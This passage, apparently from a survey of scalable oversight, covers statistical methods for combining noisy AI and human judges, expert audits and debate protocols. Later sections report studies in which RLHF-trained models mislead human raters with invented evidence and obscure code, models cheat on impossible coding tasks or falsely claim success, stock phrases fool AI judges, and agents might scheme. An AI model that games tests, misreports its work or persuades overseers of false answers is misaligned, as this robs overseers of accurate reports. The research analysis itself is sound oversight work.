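3. Take the strongest hidden factor as quality and treat the rest as confounders.
4. Weight each judge by how strongly the quality factor affects its scores.

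A second version handles categories and preferences. It finds three groups of judges that are independent given both Q and C, then uses a form of the three-annotator argument.

Zhao and colleagues' method had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical scores, up to 26.8% below majority voting. On six others with categories or preferences, one of its two versions was the most accurate on five. Dawid–Skene fell well below majority voting on two of these, with 55% accuracy against 70% on each. On one preference dataset, one version of Zhao and colleagues' method was right 69.5% of the time and the other only 54.3%, compared with 62.6% for majority voting. An engineer without correct labels wouldn't know which version to use.

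Step 3 is the weak point for oversight because it assumes that quality explains more of the judges' agreement than anything else. If a system has learned to write persuasively, persuasiveness may explain more, and the method would identify it as quality. Zhao and colleagues recognise that the assumption can fail and suggest using a small set of human-rated examples to identify the right factor. On hard claims, those ratings would need to come from people who aren't persuaded by the answers that persuade the judges.

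A test of CARE on deceptive answers gives some reason for optimism. The answers contained only a few characters or a stock phrase, such as "Thought process:", which AI judges can wrongly mark as correct. Majority voting accepted 67% of the answers with that phrase and 44% of those consisting of a semicolon, while the second version of CARE accepted none of either. For four other kinds of deceptive answer, that version still accepted between 37% and 50%. Well-argued false claims are probably harder to distinguish from good answers than a semicolon is.

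Ameur and colleagues take a more cautious approach and report a range. They choose a limit Γ on how far the three covariances and T may differ from the values that independence implies. They then keep every θ that some set of error rates could produce within that limit, and call the result a *dependence envelope*. In a simulation where three judges shared a source of error, the true success rate was 52.5%:

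| Assumption about dependence | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2% |
| Half the actual dependence | 45.7% to 54.7% |
| The actual dependence | 41.3% to 59.7% |

The range based on half the dependence happened to contain the true rate, but only the range based on the full dependence was guaranteed to contain it. Ameur and colleagues knew the right limit because they had built the simulation. They say that Γ can't come from the same three judges' votes and must come from human labels, experiments on other data, or a range fixed in advance. If none of these is available, they recommend showing how the estimate changes as Γ grows and not using the estimate to rank systems.

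Dražen Prelec and colleagues proposed the *surprisingly popular* rule in 2017. Each annotator gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the rule selects the answer that is more common than predicted. Suppose six of ten annotators accept the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia and expect 80% of people to accept it. The other four know that the capital is Canberra, but they expect 70% to accept the claim because they know the mistake is common. The average prediction is that 76% will accept the claim, but only 60% do. "False" is therefore more common than predicted, so the rule selects it even though the majority answered "true".

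This rule is promising when a minority of annotators have the expertise to know the truth and realise that others don't. If every annotator misreads the claim and accepts it, the predicted acceptance rate can't exceed the actual rate of 100%, so the rule returns the shared mistake.

### Calibrating on inferred labels

An engineer can use the output of any of these models as calibration labels. The ranking argument then guarantees that prediction sets contain the *inferred* label at the chosen rate, provided that a new claim would get its label in the same way. The engineer can meet this condition by estimating the annotators' error rates on a separate batch of claims and keeping them fixed. If the engineer instead estimates the rates on the calibration claims, each calibration label depends on the votes for all the other calibration claims, while the new claim doesn't affect the estimate.

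This is still an agreement guarantee, but the agreement is with a statistical model instead of a single annotator. Egami and Shin warn that combining several imperfect labels may reduce errors but doesn't justify treating the result as error-free. Drawing calibration labels at random according to q, as Monte Carlo conformal prediction does with annotators' votes, carries the model's uncertainty into the calibration. But if the model assigns 99.9% probability to a misreading the annotators share, nearly every draw will repeat it.

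The model's estimate of its error rate has the same weakness. In the table of 2,000 claims, the Dawid–Skene model estimates that 2.8% of the inferred labels are wrong. A careful engineer with a 90% target would allow for these errors by calibrating to 92.8% coverage. But if 200 of the claims are shared misconceptions, 12.8% of the labels are wrong, and true coverage could be as low as 80%. Coverage will be close to 80% if the AI system shares the misconceptions.

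Keeping only the claims on which all three annotators agree limits the guarantee to claims of that kind. If errors are independent, the filter reduces the share of wrong labels from 2.8% to 0.1%. If the annotators share misconceptions about 200 claims, the share rises from 12.8% to 13.8%, because the filter removes claims on which someone noticed a problem and keeps all 200 on which nobody did. To find out which situation applies, the engineer needs more reliable labels for a sample of the claims that everyone accepted.

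## Checking labels with random expert audits

In the example with 2,000 claims, all three annotators accepted 730 of them, and the votes couldn't show whether one of those 730 was false or 201 were. An expert who checks 30 of the 730, chosen at random, can tell these two cases apart. If only one is false, the expert will probably find nothing. If 201 are false, the expert will find about eight, and the chance of finding none is below one in 10,000.

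In an *expert audit*, someone relabels a random sample of cases using a more reliable and more expensive process. The audit can detect shared errors and correct an estimate based on many cheap labels.

### The audit estimator

Suppose a system has published N claims. Each claim i has a cheap label g_i from an annotator or an AI judge, coded 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". An expert audits claim i with probability p_i, which the engineer sets in advance. Let R_i be 1 if the expert audits the claim and 0 otherwise, and let A_i be the label the expert gives, or would give. The estimated share of true claims is

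θ̂ = (1/N) · Σ [ g_i + (R_i / p_i) · (A_i − g_i) ].

The g_i terms alone give the uncorrected estimate. The remaining terms correct it using the errors the audit found. Dividing by p_i makes the audited claims represent the unaudited ones too. If the expert checks one claim in ten, each error found counts ten times.

To see why this works, take a single claim and average over whether the expert audits it:

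p_i · [g_i + (A_i − g_i)/p_i] + (1 − p_i) · g_i = A_i.

The annotators' label cancels out on average. For example, a false claim that annotators accepted contributes 1 if the expert doesn't check it and 1 − 10 = −9 if the expert does. With a 10% chance of an audit, the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0, the correct value for a false claim. This holds whatever errors the annotators make, even if those errors are systematic, shared and very common.

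The method requires the engineer to draw audits at random with known probabilities, and every claim must have some chance of being audited. A claim's cheap label, g, also can't depend on that claim's own audit. If g comes from a model trained on audit labels, the engineer can split the claims into groups and predict the labels in each group with a model trained on the other groups.

Suppose annotators accepted 900 of 1,000 published claims and an expert audits 100 at random, with these results:

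| Annotators' label | Audited | Expert says true | Expert says false |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 90 | 72 | 18 |
| False | 10 | 1 | 9 |

The cheap labels give an estimate of 90%. The correction is (1 − 18)/100, or −17 percentage points, so the audited estimate is 73%, with a 95% margin of error of about 7.5 points. The 100 expert labels alone also give 73%, with a margin of 8.3 points. The cheap labels reduce the margin only slightly because they are often wrong.

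Ameur and colleagues recommend this estimator as the default whenever there is a budget for human labels. In their benchmark with 48 types of trajectory, auditing a random 12% of the target cases left an error of 1.8 to 2.0 percentage points, while correcting with measured error rates left an average error of 7.7 to 18.8 points. The audit avoids transport bias because it samples the cases whose success rate the engineer wants to know. Ameur and colleagues don't report how many target cases there were, so the comparison doesn't show which approach used fewer labels.

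They also simulated three judges whose errors increasingly overlapped. The average error rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points when the estimate used only the judges' votes, but stayed between 0.6 and 1.0 points with a 10% audit.

An engineer who watches the audit results arrive, and stops once the interval looks narrow enough, needs a *confidence sequence*, a series of wider intervals designed to all contain the true rate at once. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 runs of 3,000 cases each, recomputing ordinary 95% intervals after every case. Every interval contained the true rate in only 53.5% of runs, compared with 99.5% for a confidence sequence.

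### How many expert labels the cheap ones save

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a closely related method in 2023 under the name *prediction-powered inference*. The cheap labels are a model's predictions, and a tuning parameter λ sets how much weight they get:

θ̂ = λ · (average g over unaudited cases) + average of (A − λg) over audited cases.

With λ = 0 this is the average of the expert labels, and with λ = 1 it fully uses the predictions. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that poor predictions don't narrow the interval, but it stays valid as long as the predictions are independent of the data used for the estimate.

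According to *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), poor predictions can still make an estimate less precise. If annotators in the example had been wrong on 30% of claims, equally often in each direction, setting λ = 1 would have given a wider interval than ignoring their labels. The best λ avoids this, but the engineer has to estimate it from the audits, and that estimate is unreliable when there are few audits.

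With the best λ and many more unaudited cases than audited ones, the share of expert labels saved is about the squared correlation between the cheap and expert labels. In the example this is 22%, so 78 audits combined with the cheap labels give about the same precision as 100 audits alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) uses the same quantity to rank automatic measures of translation quality, applying it to differences in score between two translation systems. On one dataset, 95% intervals based only on a language model's scores contained the human-measured difference about 30% of the time. Combining the scores with human labels brought coverage close to 95%, with narrower intervals than human labels alone gave.

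Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the system it evaluates can at most halve the number of expert labels needed. Suppose the system gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong and the judge also makes 100 mistakes. In the best case, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers and also rejects 100 correct ones, but even then the squared correlation is only 44%. A judge that accepts every answer also makes 100 mistakes, and it saves no expert labels. The limit matters most for the strongest systems, since better judges may not exist.

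Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, measured how much eight models could reduce the need for human labels by judging one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. They used human labels to estimate each judge's error rates and then corrected its verdicts, as in the Rogan–Gladen method. On MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark, only 6 of the 56 pairings needed fewer human labels than a direct random audit. The largest reduction came when GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B; a direct audit needed 1.45 times as many labels. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have needed four times as many human labels as a direct audit. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, no pairing reduced the number of labels needed.

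These figures are optimistic because they leave out the work of finding enough wrong answers to measure how often the judge misses them. A poor judge does less damage with the audit estimator, since the engineer can set λ to zero and use only the expert labels.

### Why disagreements are not enough

Many projects send only disputed cases to an expert. In the table of 2,000 claims, annotators disagreed on 540. Having an expert settle all of these correctly reduces the share of wrong labels from 2.8% to 0.1% if annotators' errors are independent, or from 12.8% to 10.1% if annotators shared 200 misconceptions. The expert's 540 labels are the same in both situations, so they can't be used to tell whether annotators share misconceptions. Cases on which annotators agree must also have a chance of being audited.

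Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, build this into a common way of organising annotation. Software scores every item, two people label a random sample, and an adjudicator gives the final label for some of that sample. The method applies the audit correction twice:

1. Use the adjudicated items to train a model that predicts the adjudicator's label from the software's score, the two people's labels and other features of the item.
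2. Correct these predictions with the adjudicated labels, weighting each by the inverse of its chance of adjudication.
3. Use the results to correct estimates based on the software's score for all the items, weighting by the inverse of the chance that an item entered the human-labelled sample.

The method works even if the two annotators are biased and share errors. But the engineer must know both sets of probabilities, and every item in the sample must have a nonzero chance of adjudication, including items on which the annotators agree. The method can't correct afterwards for staff choosing cases by undocumented rules.

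Chew and Williams simulated 50,000 items, of which two annotators labelled about 10%. Adjudicators then labelled 25% of those, or 10% in the hardest scenario. They estimated how strongly the true label depended on another variable, a slope whose real value was 1. Treating the labels from the software, one annotator or the annotators' majority as correct gave estimates that were 0.41 to 0.85 too low, and none of the 95% intervals contained the real value. With adjudication, 94% to 96% of the intervals contained it.

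Adding the ordinary human labels to the adjudicated ones reduced the typical error by 17% in the easiest scenario and 10% in a more realistic one. In the hardest scenario, which had unreliable annotators, weak software and few adjudications, adding them made almost no difference. Oversight of difficult claims probably most resembles this scenario, so nearly all the useful information would come from the adjudicator.

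The majority vote seemed much better at estimating the overall share of positive items. It was off by less than one percentage point on average, because errors in the two directions nearly cancelled. But its 95% intervals contained the real share only 43% to 82% of the time, because they did not account for the variation in annotators' error rates between simulations.

Skipping the correction in step 2 also gave misleading results. When Chew and Williams used the trained model's predictions uncorrected, the intervals for the slope contained the true value only 65%, 26% and 7% of the time in the three scenarios.

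### Choosing which cases to audit

Auditors can check some cases with higher probability than others. The most efficient plan, *Neyman allocation*, sets the number of audits in each group of cases in proportion to the group's size times the standard deviation of the quantity the expert will measure. Groups that are nearly all true or nearly all false therefore need fewer audits than evenly mixed groups of the same size.

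The engineer must guess these standard deviations in advance, and misconceptions shared by the annotators make the guesses wrong. Suppose annotators agree that 900 claims are true and disagree about another 100, half of which are false. The engineer can run only 100 audits. The table gives the standard error of the estimated share of true claims.

| False among the 900 accepted claims | 90 accepted and 10 disputed claims audited | 50 of each audited |
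|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7 points | 1.3 points |
| 10% | 3.1 points | 3.7 points |

Concentrating the audit on disputed claims helps if the annotators are mostly right when they agree. If they share many errors, it makes the estimate less precise, because the expert checks fewer of the accepted claims and each error found there counts 18 times. The estimate is unbiased either way. In Chew and Williams' hardest scenario, where the sampling also favoured disputed items, some adjudicated items counted about 45 times.

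Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, describe ATLAS, a method that updates its allocation of expert audits after each one. They developed it for payments to landowners who protect wildlife, where the amount depends on the species identified in sensor records. In 33,403 records from Kenya, the submitted labels gave a diversity score of 8.16, while the experts' labels gave 4.94. Mistaking cattle for a lion can raise the score a lot by adding a rare species, but confusing two common, related species may hardly change it. ATLAS therefore groups records by label and camera station, predicts how experts would correct each group, and directs more audits to groups where corrections could change the score most. It reserves some audits for sampling in proportion to group size, so every record has a chance of being audited.

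To estimate the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points, ATLAS needed a median of 603 audits, compared with 4,021 for an earlier method that also let the auditor stop at any time. Most of the improvement came from better confidence sequences, since random sampling with the same sequences needed only 814. Across four datasets, ATLAS's way of choosing cases saved 4% to 26% of audits compared with random sampling. The savings were larger, 36% to 71%, for complicated scores such as species diversity. An engineer who only wants an error rate can therefore start with a simple random audit without needing many more audits.

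Sometimes the engineer needs a set of labels rather than an estimate, for example to calibrate a conformal method. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, use a random sample of expert labels to find out how often an AI model errs at each level of its stated uncertainty. They keep the model's labels where its uncertainty is below a threshold and have experts label the rest. With 95% probability, the share of final labels that differ from the experts' is within a chosen limit. With a 5% limit, experts had to label 14% fewer news articles for political leaning and 60% fewer images in a large collection of photographs. The simplest correction for label errors requires such a limit.

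An audit can also directly test a guarantee about published claims. Once the threshold is fixed, an expert checks 100 randomly chosen published claims. The engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 10% of all published claims are false only if four or fewer of the sampled claims are false.

### When the audit label is wrong

On average, the estimator equals the mean of A, the expert's label. If the expert makes errors that don't cancel out, this mean differs from the share of claims that are actually true. Chew and Williams define the true label as whatever the adjudication process would assign. Ameur and colleagues, Lin and colleagues, and Candès and colleagues treat expert labels as the reference.

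Choi and colleagues set out what happens otherwise. If the expert has miss rate m and false-alarm rate f, and a share θ of claims are true, the audit estimates

θ + m(1−θ) − fθ.

Suppose 73% of a large set of claims are true. Experts accept some of the false ones, amounting to 5% of all claims, and never reject a true one. The audit then estimates 78%. All 5 points pass into the result, and a larger audit only makes the wrong answer look more certain:

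| Random audits | Average estimate | 95% margin of error | Intervals that contain 73% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | 8.1 points | 77% |
| 400 | 78% | 4.1 points | 33% |
| 1,600 | 78% | 2.0 points | 0.2% |

(If 5% were instead the experts' miss rate, they would accept one false claim in twenty and the bias would be 0.05 × 27%, or about 1.4 points.)

Chew and Williams found the same problem in their own method. They made the adjudicator wrong on 5% of items on average, with errors more common at high values of the variable whose effect they were measuring. The estimated slope was 0.13 too low, and the share of 95% intervals containing the true value fell from 94% to 78%.

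What the engineer can do depends on how much is known about the experts' errors. Choi and colleagues distinguish three situations:

- *Negligible error.* The engineer can use the audit labels as they are.
- *Error that can be estimated.* If a still better process has checked some of the experts' labels, the engineer can estimate m and f and apply the Rogan–Gladen correction. In the example, where m is 5/27, or 18.5%, this gives back 73%. But if m is only known to lie between 10% and 30%, θ could be anywhere from 69% to 76%, and more audits wouldn't narrow that range.
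- *Unknown error.* In general, one unreliable label per case doesn't determine θ at all. The engineer needs repeated labels, adjudication or further assumptions.

Repeated labels can share the same errors, and an adjudicator who resolves disagreements can also be wrong. Estimating an expert's error rates requires a reference whose own errors are negligible or known, so at some point the engineer has to accept a reference, such as an expert answer key, without checking it against a better one.

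The same difficulty affects the calibration of AI judges. If the human labels are wrong, a judge's measured error rates reflect how often it disagrees with the labelers. Choi and colleagues show that known human error rates can be used to correct for this if the judge's errors and the human's are independent given the true label. Persuasive false claims that mislead both the judge and the human violate this assumption.

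### References that don't depend on an expert's opinion

For some claims, the engineer can replace the expert's judgment with a check that is much harder to persuade. The audit estimator stays the same, with A now recording the result of the check. Each kind of check verifies something narrower than "this answer is correct":

| Check | What it verifies | What people must still judge |
|---|---|---|
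| Proof checker, a program such as Lean | Every step of a formal proof follows from the axioms and definitions | Whether the formal statement means the same as the original claim |
| Executed tests | A program gives the expected output on the tested inputs | Whether the expected outputs are right and the tests cover the cases that matter |
| Later outcome | A predicted event did or didn't happen | Whether the outcome settles the claim, since a patient can recover after a wrong diagnosis |

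Physical measurements can also serve as references, and repeating them shows how large their random errors are. Candès and colleagues used experimentally determined protein structures to check the predictions of AlphaFold, an AI system. The mean squared deviation between the predicted and experimental structures was 3.58 on average, while it is typically about 0.36 between two experimental structures of the same protein. The random errors in the experiments are therefore small compared with the errors they are used to detect, though repetition wouldn't reveal an error that every experiment shares.

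These checks are available only for some claims, so the rest have no chance of being audited. Suppose 30% of a system's published claims cannot be checked, and the checks show that 95% of the others are true. Without assumptions about the uncheckable claims, the overall share of true claims could be anything from 66.5% to 96.5%. Narrowing that range requires people to judge the claims that no proof, test or measurement can settle.

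## Oversight of claims that humans judge poorly

An AI system may know more than the people checking it about many claims that no proof, test or measurement can settle. Error rates measured on the calibration labels may not hold for these claims, for two reasons. Trusted labels exist mainly for easier claims. And a system trained to win approval learns to avoid the errors that overseers catch, which leaves the errors they miss.

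### From easy claims to hard ones

Suppose experts can settle which claims are false at three levels of difficulty, where overseers miss 5%, 10% and 20% of false claims. The system also publishes claims two levels harder than the hardest of these. The best-fitting straight line through the three rates predicts that overseers miss 34% of false claims at that level, but if the rate keeps doubling, they miss 80%. If overseers record 10% of the claims at that level as false and wrongly reject 2% of the true ones, the miss-rate formula gives a real share of false claims of 12.5% in the first case and 44% in the second. More labels at the three lower levels would make those three rates more precise but would not show how often overseers miss false claims at higher levels.

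A test with AI overseers suggests how large the change can be. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reports runs in which a small Claude model questioned a larger one about its answers and then accepted or rejected them. The larger model was answering questions from GPQA Diamond and from the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder. Here, an answer counts as accepted only if the small model accepted it and the larger model kept its first answer throughout.

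| | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 76% | 19% |
| Wrong first answers accepted | 15% | 32% |
| Right first answers accepted | 67% | 25% |
| Accepted answers that were right | 94% | 15% |

An engineer who had calibrated on the first set would have expected 94% of accepted answers on the second to be right, but only 15% were. Part of the drop occurred because the larger model was wrong more often. If the overseer had kept its GPQA acceptance rates, this would have lowered the share to about 51%. The rest of the drop, from 51% to 15%, occurred because the overseer got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

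*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports that training language models on easy examples helps only to a limited extent on hard ones, and that the benefit shrinks as the gap in difficulty grows. This weakens the hope that people can train a system on easy claims and rely on what it learned for hard ones.

### Training for approval

Many developers train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. They fit a reward model to predict people's ratings, then train the language model to score highly on it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes answers more correct or only more convincing.

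The researchers trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer two-option questions about long passages and another to write short programs. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models, one fitted to judgments of answers on this task and the other to general chatbot preferences. For the programs, the reward was passing the two simplest tests. People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which was which. The 35 readers had the passage and three minutes per question. The 10 programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

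| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Human verdicts that were wrong | Miss rate m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers became barely more correct. Wen and colleagues computed the miss rates on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the comparison is fair. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

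Such a change can make a system meet a guarantee without becoming more accurate. Suppose 20% of a system's answers are wrong both before and after training, and overseers wrongly reject 2% of the right ones. If they miss 41.0% of the wrong answers before training, they record 13.4% of all answers as wrong. If they miss 65.1% after training, they record 8.6%, which meets a 10% target. Correcting the 8.6% with the miss rate measured before training gives an estimate of 11.5%, still far below the real 20%.

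Researchers dispute how much of this happens in ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages very short during training. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question, so the language model usually couldn't find the right answer. The reward models were never given the passage, so the reward couldn't favour the right answer.

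Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, giving both models the full text and using a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't rerun the human study or the version with the task-specific reward. The programming experiment had a milder form of the same fault. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Wen's team replies in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique, that shortened inputs are common in practice and that withholding the passage simulates the position of people who have no time to check a long source.

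Both sides' results fit one explanation, that models learn to be right when the reward distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Wen and colleagues also found that when they trained on actual correctness, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often. On hard claims, a reward that fails to make this distinction is realistic. But a model that also can't find the right answer is less typical of the capable systems that scalable oversight is meant for, so the effect sizes in the table are a poor guide to those systems.

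Later evidence points the same way but doesn't measure m. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On one of the benchmarks, it also substantially increased all four kinds of misleading language the researchers counted: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

### Errors that survive review

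*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), examines what this could mean for a plan where a wrong verdict would be very harmful. The plan is for AI agents to do most of the research on whether the next, stronger agent is safe. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which is a probability that the next agent isn't *scheming*, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be convincing and badly wrong even if the agents doing the research aren't scheming themselves.

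Their argument starts from tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that humans judge with systematic errors, such as deciding how much evidence an honesty test on a weak model provides about a stronger one. If developers train agents on human approval of such work, the agents learn to produce work that looks right to reviewers, and the remaining mistakes will mostly be ones that reviewers miss. In the miss-rate formula, m is then high for the published errors, even if reviewers catch most errors in an ordinary sample of research.

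Human research also has undetected errors, but Bowkis and colleagues expect those of AI agents to be harder to find, partly because agents make mistakes that no person would. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents also produce more work than people can review carefully, and may come to rely on arguments that people can't follow. Some models already misreport their work when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Reviewers can still catch many such errors fairly easily.

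An assessment can also be wrong when no single piece of research contains a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but that all rest on one unproven theory of how agents behave. As an illustration, suppose that the odds of scheming start even, and that each paper would certainly be favourable if the agent were safe and would be favourable half the time if it were scheming. If the papers are independent, ten favourable results reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case all ten papers would be favourable whether or not the agent was scheming. The probability of scheming is then about 9%, and more papers of the same kind could not bring it below 9%.

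Counting effective votes, as is done for panels of AI judges, would detect only part of this problem, because papers can be dependent as a group even when no two of them are correlated. The usual oversight methods don't solve it either. They break a question into parts, collect a judgment on each and combine the judgments by simple rules. Here the judgments are probabilities, and the right way to combine them depends on what the parts have in common, which people also judge badly.

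In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that an ether carried light, until experiments and a better theory ended that belief. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this can work for a dangerous AI system, because people may discover the error only when the system causes a disaster.

This argument is not based on measurements and doesn't include an estimate of how likely the failure is. It is also weaker for the near future. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, so an overly optimistic assessment of a weak agent may be exposed before it does much harm. However, people may not notice when misbehaviour stops being easy to catch. To study the problem safely, Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that experts can judge and other people can't, and research questions that were settled after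 a model's training data ends. Both provide true labels for claims that the overseers find hard to judge. But claims that experts can settle are easier than claims that no expert can, so results from these tests would again have to carry over to harder claims.

### Debate and the human answers it rests on

*Debate* is the best-developed proposal for getting better judgments from weak overseers. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, in the hope that pointing out a flaw is easier than hiding one. In mathematical versions, the debaters keep splitting the disputed question into smaller ones until they reach one the judge can answer directly.

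Experiments with people have had mixed results. AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda describes early trials in which dishonest debaters won with ambiguous language or with long arguments whose flaws were hard to find. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the result stated in its title, from an experiment in which the judges began with their own beliefs about ten scientific and technological discoveries. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

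The mathematical guarantees depend on the model of the human. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a standard model, in which each human answer is an independent random draw, even when the question is repeated. Repeating a question then removes random errors but, as with majority votes, doesn't help when most people get the question wrong.

Newer protocols change how the debaters split the question, but a human still judges the smallest parts. The last round of the protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses human judgment directly. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proves that its protocol catches a wrong answer with probability ρ^(−d), where d is the number of times the debaters split the question and ρ measures how easily wrong answers to the parts can change the answer to the whole. With ρ = 2 and ten splits,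 that is about one in a thousand. Both papers assume that the human's answers are correct. Their theorems are therefore agreement guarantees about the conclusion people would reach if they could work through the whole problem, including any mistakes they would make.

### An allowance for human error

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a debate that tolerates some systematic mistakes. Geoffrey Irving, who works at AISI, is one of the inventors of debate. His proposal assumes that humans are wrong on at most a share ε of questions, without assuming that anyone knows which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, argues that it is false:

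1. The engineer fixes a distribution of questions, written μ, on which to measure human error.
2. Bob sees the claim and chooses a set of questions to reject. The set may make up at most a share ε of μ.
3. Alice and Bob debate as usual and put their small questions to a human.
4. When one of the rejected questions comes up, Bob replaces the human's answer with any answer at all.
5. Alice wins only if her argument still holds with Bob's replacements.

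If the debate would work with humans who never made mistakes, a false claim loses, because Bob can reject exactly the questions that humans get wrong and put in the correct answers. But a true claim can also lose, because Bob can replace correct answers with wrong ones. If μ covers 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, he can overwrite 100 answers. An argument that is a single chain of steps fails, since Bob needs to change only one answer. If the claim depends on a majority of 1,001 separate answers, Alice needs 601 in her favour rather than 501. Irving concludes that, with debaters of unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her claim survives errors on a share ε of questions. He is less sure what happens with realistic debaters.

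Bob's list of rejected questions would be far too long to write down. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, once the debate's main question is known. Whenever a question comes up, the engineer restores Cliff from the saved copy and asks whether to reject it. The engineer also tests Cliff on random questions from μ to check that Cliff stays within the limit. For instance, if Cliff rejects none of 299 random questions, we can be 95% confident that the rejection rate is below 1%. These tests need no human answers. But Cliff must already have worked out which answers to reject before being saved, and Irving doesn't yet know how to build up that knowledge gradually during the debate.

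### The questions a debate generates

Irving points out that the choice of μ matters a great deal. It could describe *natural* questions, which people normally receive, or the questions that the debate generates once the debaters have learned to play well. Engineers can observe the generated questions by running the debaters. The distribution of these questions may be very strange, and it may concentrate on the small share of natural questions that people get wrong.

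A short calculation shows how bad this can be. Let ν be the distribution of generated questions and E the set of questions that humans get wrong. Suppose no question is more than w times as likely under ν as under μ. Then

human error rate in the debate = ν(E) ≤ w · μ(E) ≤ wε.

Suppose again that there are 10,000 equally likely questions and that humans are wrong on 100 of them. If half of the debaters' questions come from those 100, each comes up 50 times as often as it naturally would. The error rate rises from 1% to 50%, which is exactly the bound for w = 50. To keep the error rate in such a debate at or below 10%, humans could be wrong on at most 0.2% of natural questions. At w = 100 and ε = 1%, the bound is 100%, so it doesn't rule out any error rate.

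Bob's right to overwrite answers doesn't remove the difficulty. If the engineer measures the allowance on natural questions, then at w = 50 it may cover half of the questions that actually arise in the debate, and few true claims would survive that much interference. If the engineer measures it on generated questions, the proposal requires humans to be right on all but a fraction ε of them, but tests on natural questions show only that humans are right on at least half of the generated ones.

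The bound also assumes that w is finite and that people answer a given question equally well in both settings. But w is infinite for a question that nobody would naturally ask, and a judge who has just read a skilful argument may answer a familiar question differently. Holland and colleagues note that even truthful evidence can be framed to sway later judgments. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses the term *supervision drift* for changes in how cases relate to their imperfect labels, and studies them in data from different cell lines. Debaters who adapt to their judges could cause similar changes.

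### Wei Dai's objections

In a comment on Irving's proposal, the cryptographer Wei Dai asked how anyone could determine ε. Irving wants assumptions about humans that experiments can verify, but many of the questions in a debate have no true answers to compare the human answers with.

Irving gave two replies. In some cases, larger teams with more expertise and time can produce better answers. These give some indication of ε if the engineer also knows μ, which Irving calls hard. Otherwise, developers could choose ε by what the system can tolerate, an option Irving says "isn't amazing". They would raise ε until the debates stop making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly.

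The first reply amounts to an expert audit and has the same weakness when the experts share the judges' mistakes. With the second, ε is no longer an estimate of human error. Suppose useful work becomes impossible above ε = 0.5%, but humans are wrong on 2% of questions. The debates could proceed with ε set to 0.5%, but the guarantee wouldn't apply to them. An engineer could still honestly report that a verdict holds *if* humans are wrong on at most 0.5% of questions, but the choice of ε gives no reason to believe that condition is met.

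Wei Dai's other objection was that few arguments may survive Bob's interference. He replaced the human with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that always correctly reports whether a computer program will eventually stop. Suppose Alice claims that one particular program stops, and μ is spread evenly over all programs. The answers that bear on that program make up a tiny fraction of μ, so Bob can overwrite all of them. Alice then wins only if she can prove her claim without the device, so the device doesn't help her.

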